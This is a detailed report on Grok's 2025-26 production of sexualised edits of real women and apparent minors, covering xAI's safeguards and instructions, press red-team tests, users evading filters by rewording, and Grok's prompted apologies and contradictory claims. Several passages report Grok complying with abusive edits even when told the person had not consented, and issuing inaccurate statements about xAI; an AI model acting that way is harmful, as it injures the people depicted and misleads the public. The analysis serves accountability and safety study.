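xAI is in a much better position to count, since its own systems generate every image. Neither xAI nor X responded when the Times asked for comment on its estimate. Regulators can demand records that researchers cannot get, and Ofcom's inquiry was still open when it last updated Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

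## Why Grok complied: its design, branding and safeguards

xAI had safeguards in place before December 2025. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered both requests and finished images, moderated content and checked images against lists of known CSAM. As far as outsiders can tell, these measures mainly targeted children, full nudity and files that the authorities already knew about. Most users were asking for an adult woman in a bikini, underwear or see-through clothes, and such requests could pass all of those checks.

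### Where a company can stop a harmful image

A company that runs an image generator can intervene at six points:

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes sexual or abusive pictures before the model learns from them | Some pictures slip through, and a filtered model may still be able to make such images |
| Written rules and trained refusals | Teach the model to turn down certain requests | The model has to guess what the user intends |
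| Checking the request | Looks for banned words or meanings before the model makes anything | Misses harmless-sounding wording and blocks some innocent requests |
| Detecting real people and apparent age | Applies stricter rules to photos of real people and children | Both are hard to judge from a picture |
| Checking the finished image | Looks for nudity or sexual content, or for a match with a known illegal file | A nudity filter can let bikinis through, and a new image matches nothing on file |
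| Checking before publication | Holds an image back until software or a person has reviewed it in context | Slows replies, and a picture does not show whether the person consented |

xAI could use all six because Grok runs on its own systems. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lose most of this control once they release a model. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe tens of thousands of modified versions designed to make non-consensual intimate images.

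### Training data

A model's training data limits the images it can generate. DeepNude, a nudify app from 2019, could not undress men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, according to Ding and colleagues. General image collections gathered from the web are much harder to clean. Researchers have found pornography and known CSAM in some of the most widely used collections, and models can produce abuse imagery even after developers have filtered their training data.

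Outsiders know little about what xAI removed from Grok's training data, and the claim that it trained Grok on CSAM remains an allegation. There is some evidence about how staff later refined the model. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published on 2 February 2026, reports that xAI originally advised reviewers to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 this had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. xAI appears to have loosened its rules, though companies also need labelled nudes to train filters that detect them.

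### Written rules and the "good intent" instruction

xAI publishes some of the standing instructions that Grok receives before a conversation. In January 2026 the news site Ars Technica drew attention to one passage. The instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and added that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage, according to Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. xAI had last updated its public safety guidelines two months earlier.

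The headline goes further than the text. The same instructions, which xAI ranked above all others, prohibited help with CSAM. A longer copy that GitHub user pre63 posted in *Safety Instructions* in December 2025 shows that the ban included fictional depictions.

That copy's list of prohibited activities covers child abuse, weapons, drugs, hacking and attacks on infrastructure, but not sexualised pictures of real adults. This gap probably matters more than the "good intent" line. The copy also includes an instruction not to "enforce additional content policies". A model that literally followed this list had no specific reason to refuse to put a woman in a bikini. Other rules or training must have applied, since Grok sometimes refused nude edits and cited consent. The copy describes the Grok 4 chatbot, and it is unclear how far the same text applied to the reply account or the image model.

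Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells AI safety checks, told Belanger that a rule about "clear intent" means little in practice because users can hide what they want. He added that even a well-meant request can go wrong if the training data links ordinary phrases to young-looking people or revealing clothes. In August 2025, xAI had already acknowledged that bad intent was hard to tell from "mere curiosity", though it still expected Grok to decline the clear cases.

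xAI's rules for users had a similar gap. Its Acceptable Use Policy prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", and many bikini pictures are arguably not pornographic. A later version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". X had made a broader promise in 2024, when it adopted voluntary principles against image-based sexual abuse, including abuse with fake images.

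### Filters on requests and images

xAI gave the Privacy Commissioner only one example of a request filter. It was a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, and it looked for words such as "child". xAI and X Corp. said that "adversarial users" had got around their safeguards with innocuous-sounding words.

This is a weakness of word filters, and sometimes the sexual element is in an attached picture instead of the text. Fontana and colleagues argue that a safeguard has to check the original photo, the request and the result together.

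Recognising real people is generally difficult, but it is easier when users are editing photos, because a picture taken from a stranger's post very often shows a real person. A company can therefore apply stricter rules to all such pictures without identifying anyone. xAI had made a similar distinction for the spicy setting at its launch, but not for the reply account. Musk later said that Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", a rule that works only if the system can distinguish imaginary people from real ones.

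Software for estimating age was also available. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used an ordinary Google model to flag people who looked 18 or younger. Such a tool would make mistakes, but a mistake matters less if it only stops Grok from altering a photo.

The data from Fontana and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a fuller check might wrongly refuse requests. Their AI model compared the request, the original picture and the result in about 50,000 conversations, and the human reviewer judged that it had wrongly flagged 1,117 of them. If xAI had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the confirmed cases and wrongly refused about 2.3% of the other conversations.

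The check would work less well in practice. The model missed fewer than 2% of the real cases in a validation sample of 200 conversations, but the team had deliberately chosen flagged conversations for half of that sample. In ordinary traffic, where unflagged conversations are far more common, the share of cases missed could be considerably higher. Users would also learn to work around the check. Still, a university team ran this model on its own computers, so a large AI company could have run a similar check in early 2026.

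Software usually detects known CSAM by comparing a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with a database of illegal files. This works well against copies of old material, but a newly edited photo has no entry in the database. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, this is why X's existing filters did not automatically catch Grok's images.

Three teenagers allege in a complaint that xAI bypassed hash-matching, content filters and adversarial testing, according to Quartz. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it did use hash lists. Neither account is conclusive, but hash-matching alone would have stopped few of the new images.

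Georges recommended having several independent systems check both requests and results, because "you can't rely on the generator to self-police". AetherLab sells such systems, but the technical argument is sound, since a model that has learned to associate women with revealing clothes is poorly suited to checking its own pictures.

There is no public evidence that xAI had an effective check on images before Grok posted them. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking at that stage whether an edit sexualises a real person. This would have mattered more for Grok than for chatbots that answer in private, because Grok's reply account posted its failures publicly. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service in how it worked.

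Some researchers are trying to protect photos by adding small changes that disrupt AI editing. *BODYBENCH* (2026) evaluates such defences against nudification. These defences could help when a company's safeguards fail, but people would have to treat each photo before posting it, and unprotected copies already online could still be edited.

### How other chatbots handled similar requests

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot in January 2026, after X had announced its first restrictions. Nine reporters gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They often told it that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

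Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from reporters in mid-January and 29 of 43 near the end of the month. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or near-identical requests every time.

Of the 24 requests that Grok did not fulfil, only seven produced a message saying the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave an error, did not answer or made a picture of somebody else, so some of the apparent refusals may have been technical failures.

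The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, and they did not disguise what they wanted. Their test therefore shows how the chatbots handled openly abusive requests, which are the easiest to recognise. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to users who keep rewording a request.

Other companies' tools had failed to stop such users only weeks earlier. *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, published by WIRED, described people exchanging tips for making bikini deepfakes with Gemini and ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI may have tightened their filters before the Reuters test, or the reporters' blunt requests may have been easier to catch.

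Later checks also gave mixed results. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that in July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused a bikini request, while free Grok returned an error. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard found the same month that a weakness already known to affect ChatGPT's image safeguards also affected Grok's.

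### Spicy mode and the marketing of Grok

xAI had sold Grok as the less restricted chatbot from the start. It launched Grok in 2023 as an edgy, occasionally vulgar alternative to what Musk called "woke" competitors. When Grok gained its first image generator in August 2024, the tool lacked most of the safeguards that were standard in the industry, and Musk promoted Grok as "the most fun AI in the world", according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*.

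In July 2025 xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that included instructions for Ani to be sexual, possessive and jealous. Instructions for other companions also focused on keeping users in the conversation.

Grok Imagine followed in August with four video settings: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. Musk called the early version "optimized for maximum fun", according to eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett*. A reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on first using the tool, without asking for nudity (*Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes*, 2025). In a passage quoted in RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, the reporter noted that the video generators Google Veo and OpenAI Sora had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity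 deepfakes.

The Swift videos were an early sign that spicy mode could produce videos that broke xAI's own rule against pornographic depictions of real people. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) criticises the product for "actively celebrat[ing]" its missing guardrails. In October, xAI was still promoting spicy mode as a way to explore "edgier, more visually daring narratives", according to FindLaw's account of a lawsuit against the company.

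The January images on X came mostly from the reply account's photo editing, not from Spicy mode. Spicy mode is still relevant because it shows that xAI treated sexual content as a selling point. A company that does this can't simply refuse all sexual requests, so it needs a particularly reliable way to tell invented adults from real people.

### Inside xAI in 2025

Siddiqui and colleagues give the fullest account of the company's internal decisions. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, and obtained internal documents. Some interviewees spoke anonymously. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment.

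In spring 2025 xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would work with sexual, violent and disturbing material. Two former employees confirmed receiving it. After leaving his government role in May, Musk spent much of his time at xAI's offices and pressed for a new measure of success called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot.

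For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the interviewees, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens in similar roles. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had its own safety teams, and senior leaders at xAI also oversaw product safety and model behaviour. But three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, about three weeks before X introduced the "Edit image" button.

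X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. From spring 2025, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

This estimate is much higher than the roughly one in five that Reuters found for public bikini requests on 2 January. The employee was recalling an impression from internal work, while Reuters watched for only ten minutes and may have missed later replies. Still, a filter or heavy traffic seems to have stopped some of the requests Reuters counted.

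### Deliberate choice, haste or unavoidable misuse

The strongest evidence of deliberate choice is in xAI's own products and documents, which show that the company decided to permit sexual content, advertised it and told Grok not to add content rules of its own. This does not show that xAI wanted users to undress real people. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, which is consistent with the reply account refusing to produce full nudity.

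Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm that filed the case for the three teenagers, alleges that xAI knowingly designed Grok to make explicit images of real people and refused to adopt protections that "every other major AI company" used. By July, the plaintiffs were also suing a second AI developer, Stability AI (Michigan Public, 2026).

Haste explains some of what went wrong. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, but updated the assessment to cover Grok Imagine only in March 2026, about eight months after the new model replaced Aurora. The small safety team, the departures and the poor contact between X and xAI also suggest haste. But haste explains the bad launch better than what followed, because by the time the button appeared, xAI had had more than seven months since the first press reports to restrict edits of other people's photos.

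The companies' explanation, that hostile users bypassed the safeguards, has some independent support. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI policy at Stanford, told PBS that effective safeguards are "really difficult to implement" even in good faith, because users find creative ways to evade them. She also said she could not see Grok's internal systems. Fontana and colleagues confirmed roughly 3% of image conversations as abusive after xAI's January changes, so some misuse continued despite the added filters, although better filters might have reduced it further.

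This explanation doesn't account for the January surge. Many users openly asked Grok to put people in bikinis or remove their clothes, and the chatbot still complied when Reuters reporters said that the person had not consented. The share of revealing images also fell steeply by mid-January, once xAI began restricting the reply account. This suggests that xAI could have prevented much of the abuse with measures already available to it, although the change in who could use the account may have contributed to the fall.

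## What Grok, xAI and Elon Musk said

A user told Grok to write an apology for sexualising two young girls, and in early January 2026 many news outlets reported the result as an apology from Grok. Meanwhile, xAI was sending journalists a three-word automated reply, and Elon Musk and X were warning users about the consequences of making illegal images.

### The apology

On 28 December a user asked Grok to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", and Grok posted the picture, according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. X later suspended the user's account. The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) describes how another user then questioned Grok about the picture. The user asked how old the girls looked, and Grok estimated early to mid teens. The user next asked about the legal consequences, and on 30 December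 Grok listed prison terms and fines under US federal law. The user then asked for a "heartfelt apology note".

Grok generated a letter, addressed "Dear Community", that expressed deep regret, put the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and called the incident "a failure in safeguards". Most of this had already come up in the exchange. The letter also said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues", which only xAI could confirm. The London Economic dates the letter to 1 January and The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* dates it to 31 December, possibly because of time zones.

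Other users got different versions of the apology. When one asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote a letter that dismissed the picture as "just pixels" and suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation "maybe log off", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). On 2 January Grok rewrote the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic Star Wars character.

The press mostly reported the first version, often without mentioning the request behind it. Newsweek ran a headline that Grok "Apologizes". CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* stated that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) explained only below the headline that a user had asked for the apology. The Daily Beast also mentioned the request, but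 its headline attributed the admission to X. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* even reported that the people behind the chatbot had apologised.

When Techdirt checked on 7 January, most of these articles were still online with their misleading headlines. It noted a change only at Reuters, which had replaced its original headline, "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'", and added its own reporting.

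### Why a chatbot's text is not a company statement

A language model generates words that fit the request and the conversation so far. If a user asks for remorse, the model can write remorsefully without any information about what the company's staff know or have decided. Grok took the opposite position on the same picture in the defiant letter, so neither letter is good evidence of whether xAI was sorry.

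Grok's factual answers were also inconsistent. On 1 January it told a user that there had been "isolated cases" of images of minors in minimal clothing. The next day it told another user that it did not generate any images of children in bikinis. It also promised Ashley St. Clair that it would make no more pictures of her, but other users continued to get them.

Grok's statements about xAI's plans can be accurate, because it can pick up information from posts on X, including posts by xAI's staff. But a reader can't tell an accurate statement from an invented one without checking another source.

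Journalists had one good reason to be confused, because xAI sometimes uses the Grok account for real announcements. In July 2025, after Grok published antisemitic posts, the account posted an apology for its "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributed the apology to the xAI team, and Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, also thought it looked like an official statement. The January apology, however, was a reply to a user who had asked for one, and anyone who opened the thread could see the request.

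Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American group that campaigns against sexual violence, repeated the mistake when he criticised xAI for "saying" that the cases were isolated. The word "isolated" came from Grok. The Present Age argued that such headlines let xAI's executives avoid scrutiny, because readers would assume that somebody at the company had identified the problem and was fixing it.

### The "lapses in safeguards" post

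Reuters' original headline was based on separate posts, which *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quoted at length. The Grok reply account published the main one on 2 January, after a user had raised concerns: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." According to Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026), another Grok reply included a warning that xAI could face "potential DOJ probes or lawsuits".

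The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the "lapses" statement, and got the automated reply. The model almost certainly wrote the statement, since the post answered a user in the same way as Grok's other replies. xAI does not appear to have confirmed it.

One employee, Parsa Tajik, offered the closest thing to a confirmation at the time, thanking a user for flagging the problem and writing that "the team is looking into further tightening" the guardrails. Tajik did not mention minors or an urgent fix. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that Tajik's post came before the "lapses" post, which echoed it.

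X Corp. and xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had begun investigating on 28 December, so the post may have been right that work was under way. But it was a poor guide to what would happen, as was Grok's very similar reply in May 2025.

### What xAI and X said

xAI's automated reply to the press was "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters, CTV, CBS News and The Daily Beast all received it. The Daily Beast also wrote to xAI's safety team, whose own automatic reply directed it to a child safety team that did not immediately respond. Some outlets printed "Legacy Media Lies" as though xAI were responding to their findings. An automatic message can't deny a particular report, though somebody at xAI had chosen to dismiss journalists' questions before reading them.

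X made its first substantive statement on 3 January, when its Safety account said that the company removed illegal content (including CSAM), permanently suspended accounts and worked with the authorities where necessary. It added that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's government affairs account repeated the policy the next day, according to PTI's *Elon Musk's X to remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users*.

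When Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, X referred the BBC to the same post, as the BBC's *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* reports. New terms of service that took effect on 15 January also made users responsible for the AI content they created, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

The Safety post did not mention Grok's safeguards or the pictures of women in bikinis, many of which may have been legal where users made them. On 6 January, three days after the warning, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had posted in under five minutes.

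### Musk's statements

On 2 January, Musk reacted with laughing emojis to AI edits of famous people in bikinis, including one of himself. When a user compared their feed to a bar packed with bikini-clad women, he replied with another laughing emoji, according to Reuters. Musk was treating the trend as a joke while complaints from women were already circulating on X, though these posts don't show him laughing at pictures of private individuals.

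**3 January.** The X user DogeDesigner argued that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen, according to IANS's *Using Grok to make illegal content will result in same consequences*. Musk replied with the warning that X's Safety account then quoted, and added in another post, "We're not kidding".

**9 and 10 January.** British ministers were threatening to ban X. Musk shared a post complaining that they had singled out his platform when other AI programs could also put women in bikinis, and added, "They want any excuse for censorship." He also shared a post asking "So what if Grok can put people in bikinis?", according to Radio Royal's *Elon Musk says backlash to AI chatbot deepfake images is excuse for censorship*. He asked why the British government was "so fascist" in response to a chart of arrests for online posts. According to The Spectator Australia, Musk reposted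 a fake picture of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini during the dispute and later deleted it.

WIRED had found in December that users could also get bikini deepfakes of women from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, which supported Musk's point about other products. But those chatbots did not post the results under the women's own photos. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) argues that free-speech rhetoric was obscuring who was responsible for the harm.

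In polling quoted by the New Statesman (2026), 97% of British voters thought AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 96% said the same about adults. The questions covered explicit content, so the polling doesn't show what voters thought of bikini pictures or of banning X.

On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, and added, "Literally zero." He conceded that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts could sometimes produce unexpected results, but said the company fixed such bugs immediately. He also challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and Huo reported for NPR that several quickly did. The same day, X announced new limits on editing images of real people.

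After January, the companies took the same position in formal proceedings. They told the Privacy Commissioner that users were primarily responsible for what they generated, and xAI sued a user. French prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in Paris in April, but he did not attend.

### "Literally zero"

Musk's 14 January statement covered only naked images of minors, and only those he knew of. As *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* points out, it does not rule out bikini pictures and other sexualised edits. Some reports described the statement more broadly, including Etyang (2026), *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content*, which has him insisting that there was "literally zero" evidence that Grok had generated illegal images of minors.

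The claim has some support when read that way. The Grok reply account usually refused full nudity, and most of the sexualised images of girls and very young women that AI Forensics found showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Internet Watch Foundation had found no criminal images from Grok on X itself.

But six days before Musk's post, the foundation had reported topless images of girls on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. WIRED had also described sexual videos from standalone Grok that possibly showed minors. These were credible public warnings, although neither report proves that Grok made naked images of children, because the first relied on an allegation about which tool was used and the second on judging age by appearance. Musk could have been unaware of such images on 14 January only if he had not seen these reports or did not believe them.

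In September 2025 Business Insider reported that 12 current and former xAI workers had regularly encountered sexual material involving child abuse while working on Grok. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, told Business Insider that xAI had filed none in 2024. The center received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year. xAI may have had nothing to report, or may not have looked hard enough, so its executives' lack of awareness is weak evidence that the images did not exist.

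### Whether users are responsible

Users clearly bear much of the responsibility. They picked the victims and wrote the requests, and many kept asking for more after women objected. They may also have broken the law, and Techdirt, which is highly critical of Musk, thought the press was underestimating their legal risk. Punishing them could help, especially since a small group of repeat users accounted for more than half of the cases Fontana and colleagues later found.

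There is also a good argument for some leniency towards developers, which Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explained to PBS in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* (Landers, Cuevas and Craig). Developers normally test a model by attacking it as a malicious user would, but US law makes no exception for testing that produces illegal imagery, so they have to look for weaknesses "with one hand tied behind their backs", while abusers face no such restraint. Pfefferkorn wants legal protection for testing in good faith.

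This helps explain failures involving children, but not why Grok edited photos of adult women to put them in bikinis when strangers asked. xAI's staff could have tested that legally with photos of themselves, as nine Reuters reporters did.

The comparison with a pen fails for a similar reason. Someone with a pen has to draw the picture and find a way to publish it, whereas Grok did both. xAI also decided which requests Grok would refuse. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

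The events of early January also show how much control the companies had over what Grok posted. Grok was still posting at least 18 revealing images a minute three days after Musk and X threatened users with consequences. The rate fell sharply only after X limited the reply account's image features to paying subscribers.

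## The restrictions xAI imposed and how well they worked

xAI and X restricted Grok's image features in several steps, most of them between January and March 2026. The January steps largely ended the flood of sexualised pictures on X. They barely touched standalone Grok, which continued to make such pictures, at first for free.

| Change | What it applied to | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January: images for subscribers only | Reply account | Paying users, the "Edit image" button, standalone Grok |
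| 14 January: no editing of real people into revealing clothing | Reply account, all users worldwide | Standalone Grok |
| 14 January: geoblocks | Users in countries where such images are illegal | Users everywhere else |
| By 19 March: Grok Imagine for subscribers only | Standalone Grok | Paying users |
| During 2026: a setting to block Grok edits | Single photos posted from X's iOS app, if the user turned it on | All other photos |
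| Disclosed on 14 October: stricter age checks | Who can view pornography on X | What Grok can generate |

### The subscription requirement on X

On 8 January X limited the reply account's image generation and editing to paid subscribers. (Futurism (2026) dates the change to 9 January, probably because of time zones.) The rule did not restrict what subscribers could ask for, so they could still have Grok undress a stranger in a public reply. Everyone else could still use the "Edit image" button or standalone Grok for free.

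X defended the requirement as an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). There is a reasonable case for it, since subscribers leave payment details, which makes them easier to trace and makes it harder for them to return with a new account after a ban. A fee also deters people who were joining in only because it was free and quick.

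The number of images fell sharply, and so did the share that showed people in minimal attire. A fee that deterred everyone equally would have left the share unchanged, so either the fee deterred people who wanted sexualised images more than it deterred others, or xAI was tightening its filters at the same time. Tighter filtering seems likely, since X announced a block on sexualised edits on 14 January.

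Critics said X was now selling the harmful feature. Users could keep making non-consensual sexual images "as long as they pay up", as Futurism put it. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, objected that a paywall only changes who can request an edit, so the image tool still needs limits on which edits it makes. When Virginia sued in November, it alleged that people could still produce abusive images after the change. Its complaint also accuses SpaceX of seeing "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make explicit deepfakes, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. That accusation is about Grok in general and doesn't show that X introduced the paywall to profit from the trend.

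The critics have the better argument. X said on 14 January that it had blocked the edits for everyone, and it could have done so on 8 January, so the paywall was at best a stopgap. The paywall also failed to deter many people. The 839 users in Fontana and colleagues' sample got their pictures when the reply account was supposed to serve only subscribers, so presumably nearly all of them were paying.

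Identifying users also helps only if xAI passes that information on. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports since the beginning of 2025, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). These figures cover free users as well as subscribers, and many of the reports may predate the paywall, so they are only indirect evidence of how much payment details helped.

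### The block and the geoblocks of 14 January

X announced the main restriction through its Safety account on 14 January. The company said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (The Washington Times, 2026). X kept the paywall, but the new restriction applied to everyone, including subscribers.

The announcement was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The block applied to the Grok account on X, whereas Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the measures as reining in spicy mode, which is a setting in Grok Imagine. The announcement also mentioned clothes but not poses, which some users had also asked Grok to change.

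X also announced geoblocks, which Landers and colleagues described as preventing Grok from creating images of people in revealing swimwear or underwear in places where the law prohibits it. X did not name those places, so it had to judge for itself what each country's law allowed, and outsiders had no list to check the blocks against.

A geoblock depends on where the user is. The Media Leader pointed out that a paying user in a country where such images are legal could, in theory, still make them of somebody in a country where they are illegal. This gap is serious on a worldwide network, because blocking British users does little to protect a woman in Britain if a stranger abroad can alter her photo and her friends can see the result.

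British officials welcomed the changes within a day. Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. xAI and X made further promises to Asian governments that had blocked Grok.

### The first press tests

Journalists began testing the new limits almost immediately. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, found that it was still easy to get Grok to edit photographs of real people into sexualised poses. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that some safety measures seemed to be working on X, but that Grok's standalone app and website could apparently still make "undress"-style images and pornography.

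Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests, but reworded ones could still succeed. X's announcement covered "real people" of either sex, so a filter that protected women better than men was narrower than the announced rule. xAI may have concentrated on the kind of request that had caused the outcry.

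These were quick checks by reporters, without a fixed number of requests, and they show that gaps existed but not how often Grok complied.

### Reuters: telling Grok that the person had not consented

In the most informative test, nine Reuters reporters submitted photos of themselves and one another to Grok, describing the person in the photo as a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit. Grok complied with 67% of requests (29 of 43) on 27 and 28 January, down from 82% (45 of 55) on 14 to 16 January.

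In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. One London reporter told Grok that a male colleague had been abused as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok continued to make them.

Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* notes that the reporters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round was due to a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is plausible, because two rounds of this size would differ by this much roughly one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had stayed the same. That calculation treats each request as independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation.

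The reporters tested the Grok chatbot, and Reuters found that the public reply account was no longer producing images on the earlier scale. X's promise covered only the reply account, so these results don't contradict it. But someone who wanted to humiliate a colleague could still get the picture privately from the chatbot and then post or send it.

### CBS News: the same request in three places

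On 26 January, CBS News tested the Grok tool for verified users on X and the free standalone app, using a photo of one of its reporters, who had consented. It ran the tests from a device in Britain, including over connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok produced pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026).

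This is harder to reconcile with the 14 January announcement than the Reuters results are, because one of the two routes was on X itself. If, as X might reply, the block covered only the public account and X had not listed Britain or Belgium among the geoblocked countries, then neither measure protected people in those countries from a verified user with the in-app tool, twelve days after X told the public it had dealt with the problem.

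Grok's replies to CBS News also included the explanation that it treated the request as fictional image editing because "I don't know who they are". Like its apologies, this text is poor evidence of the rules xAI had given it, but it is consistent with what Grok did. It also points to a weakness in Musk's distinction between imaginary and real people. A system that treats everyone it can't identify as imaginary will protect celebrities but not the private individuals whom strangers were targeting.

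### The reply account in February and March

Fontana and colleagues' data on the public reply account date from after the January block, so they also show how the block worked in ordinary use. In roughly 900 of the abusive conversations the researchers confirmed, the user had asked for more revealing clothes, which is almost exactly what X had said the account would no longer do.

The block still seems to have reduced sexualised images substantially, since their share of about 3% is far below those from early January, even allowing for the stricter definition. But X had promised more than a reduction, as its statement described a measure that prevented such edits for all users.

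Ofcom also announced its own test on 17 February, a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In an audit like this, researchers can try the same request from different kinds of account. Ofcom's October update on the case did not include the results.

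### Grok Imagine becomes a paid product

Standalone Grok, which produced the most explicit pictures, was the last version xAI restricted. In mid-March its image tools still seemed to be free, according to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). By 19 March, xAI required a subscription for Grok Imagine on the website and the app.

Anyone whom the January paywall turned away from the reply account could therefore use a free and less restricted alternative from the same company for about ten weeks. This weakens the argument that X's paywall was a protective measure, because charging for one route may move people to another, where outsiders can no longer count the images.

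The March change had the same weakness as the January one, in that it left the tool available to people who paid.

In April, NBC reported that people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok. X's Safety account replied that the company strictly prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people", but didn't say whether xAI would change anything.

### WIRED's findings in June

In June 2026 WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on the standalone Grok website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the consent of the women shown, according to its article *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). Some of the material was animated or obviously invented, but some was photorealistic. The material depicted several celebrities and a member of the US Congress. A few of the links had appeared on X in the preceding days.

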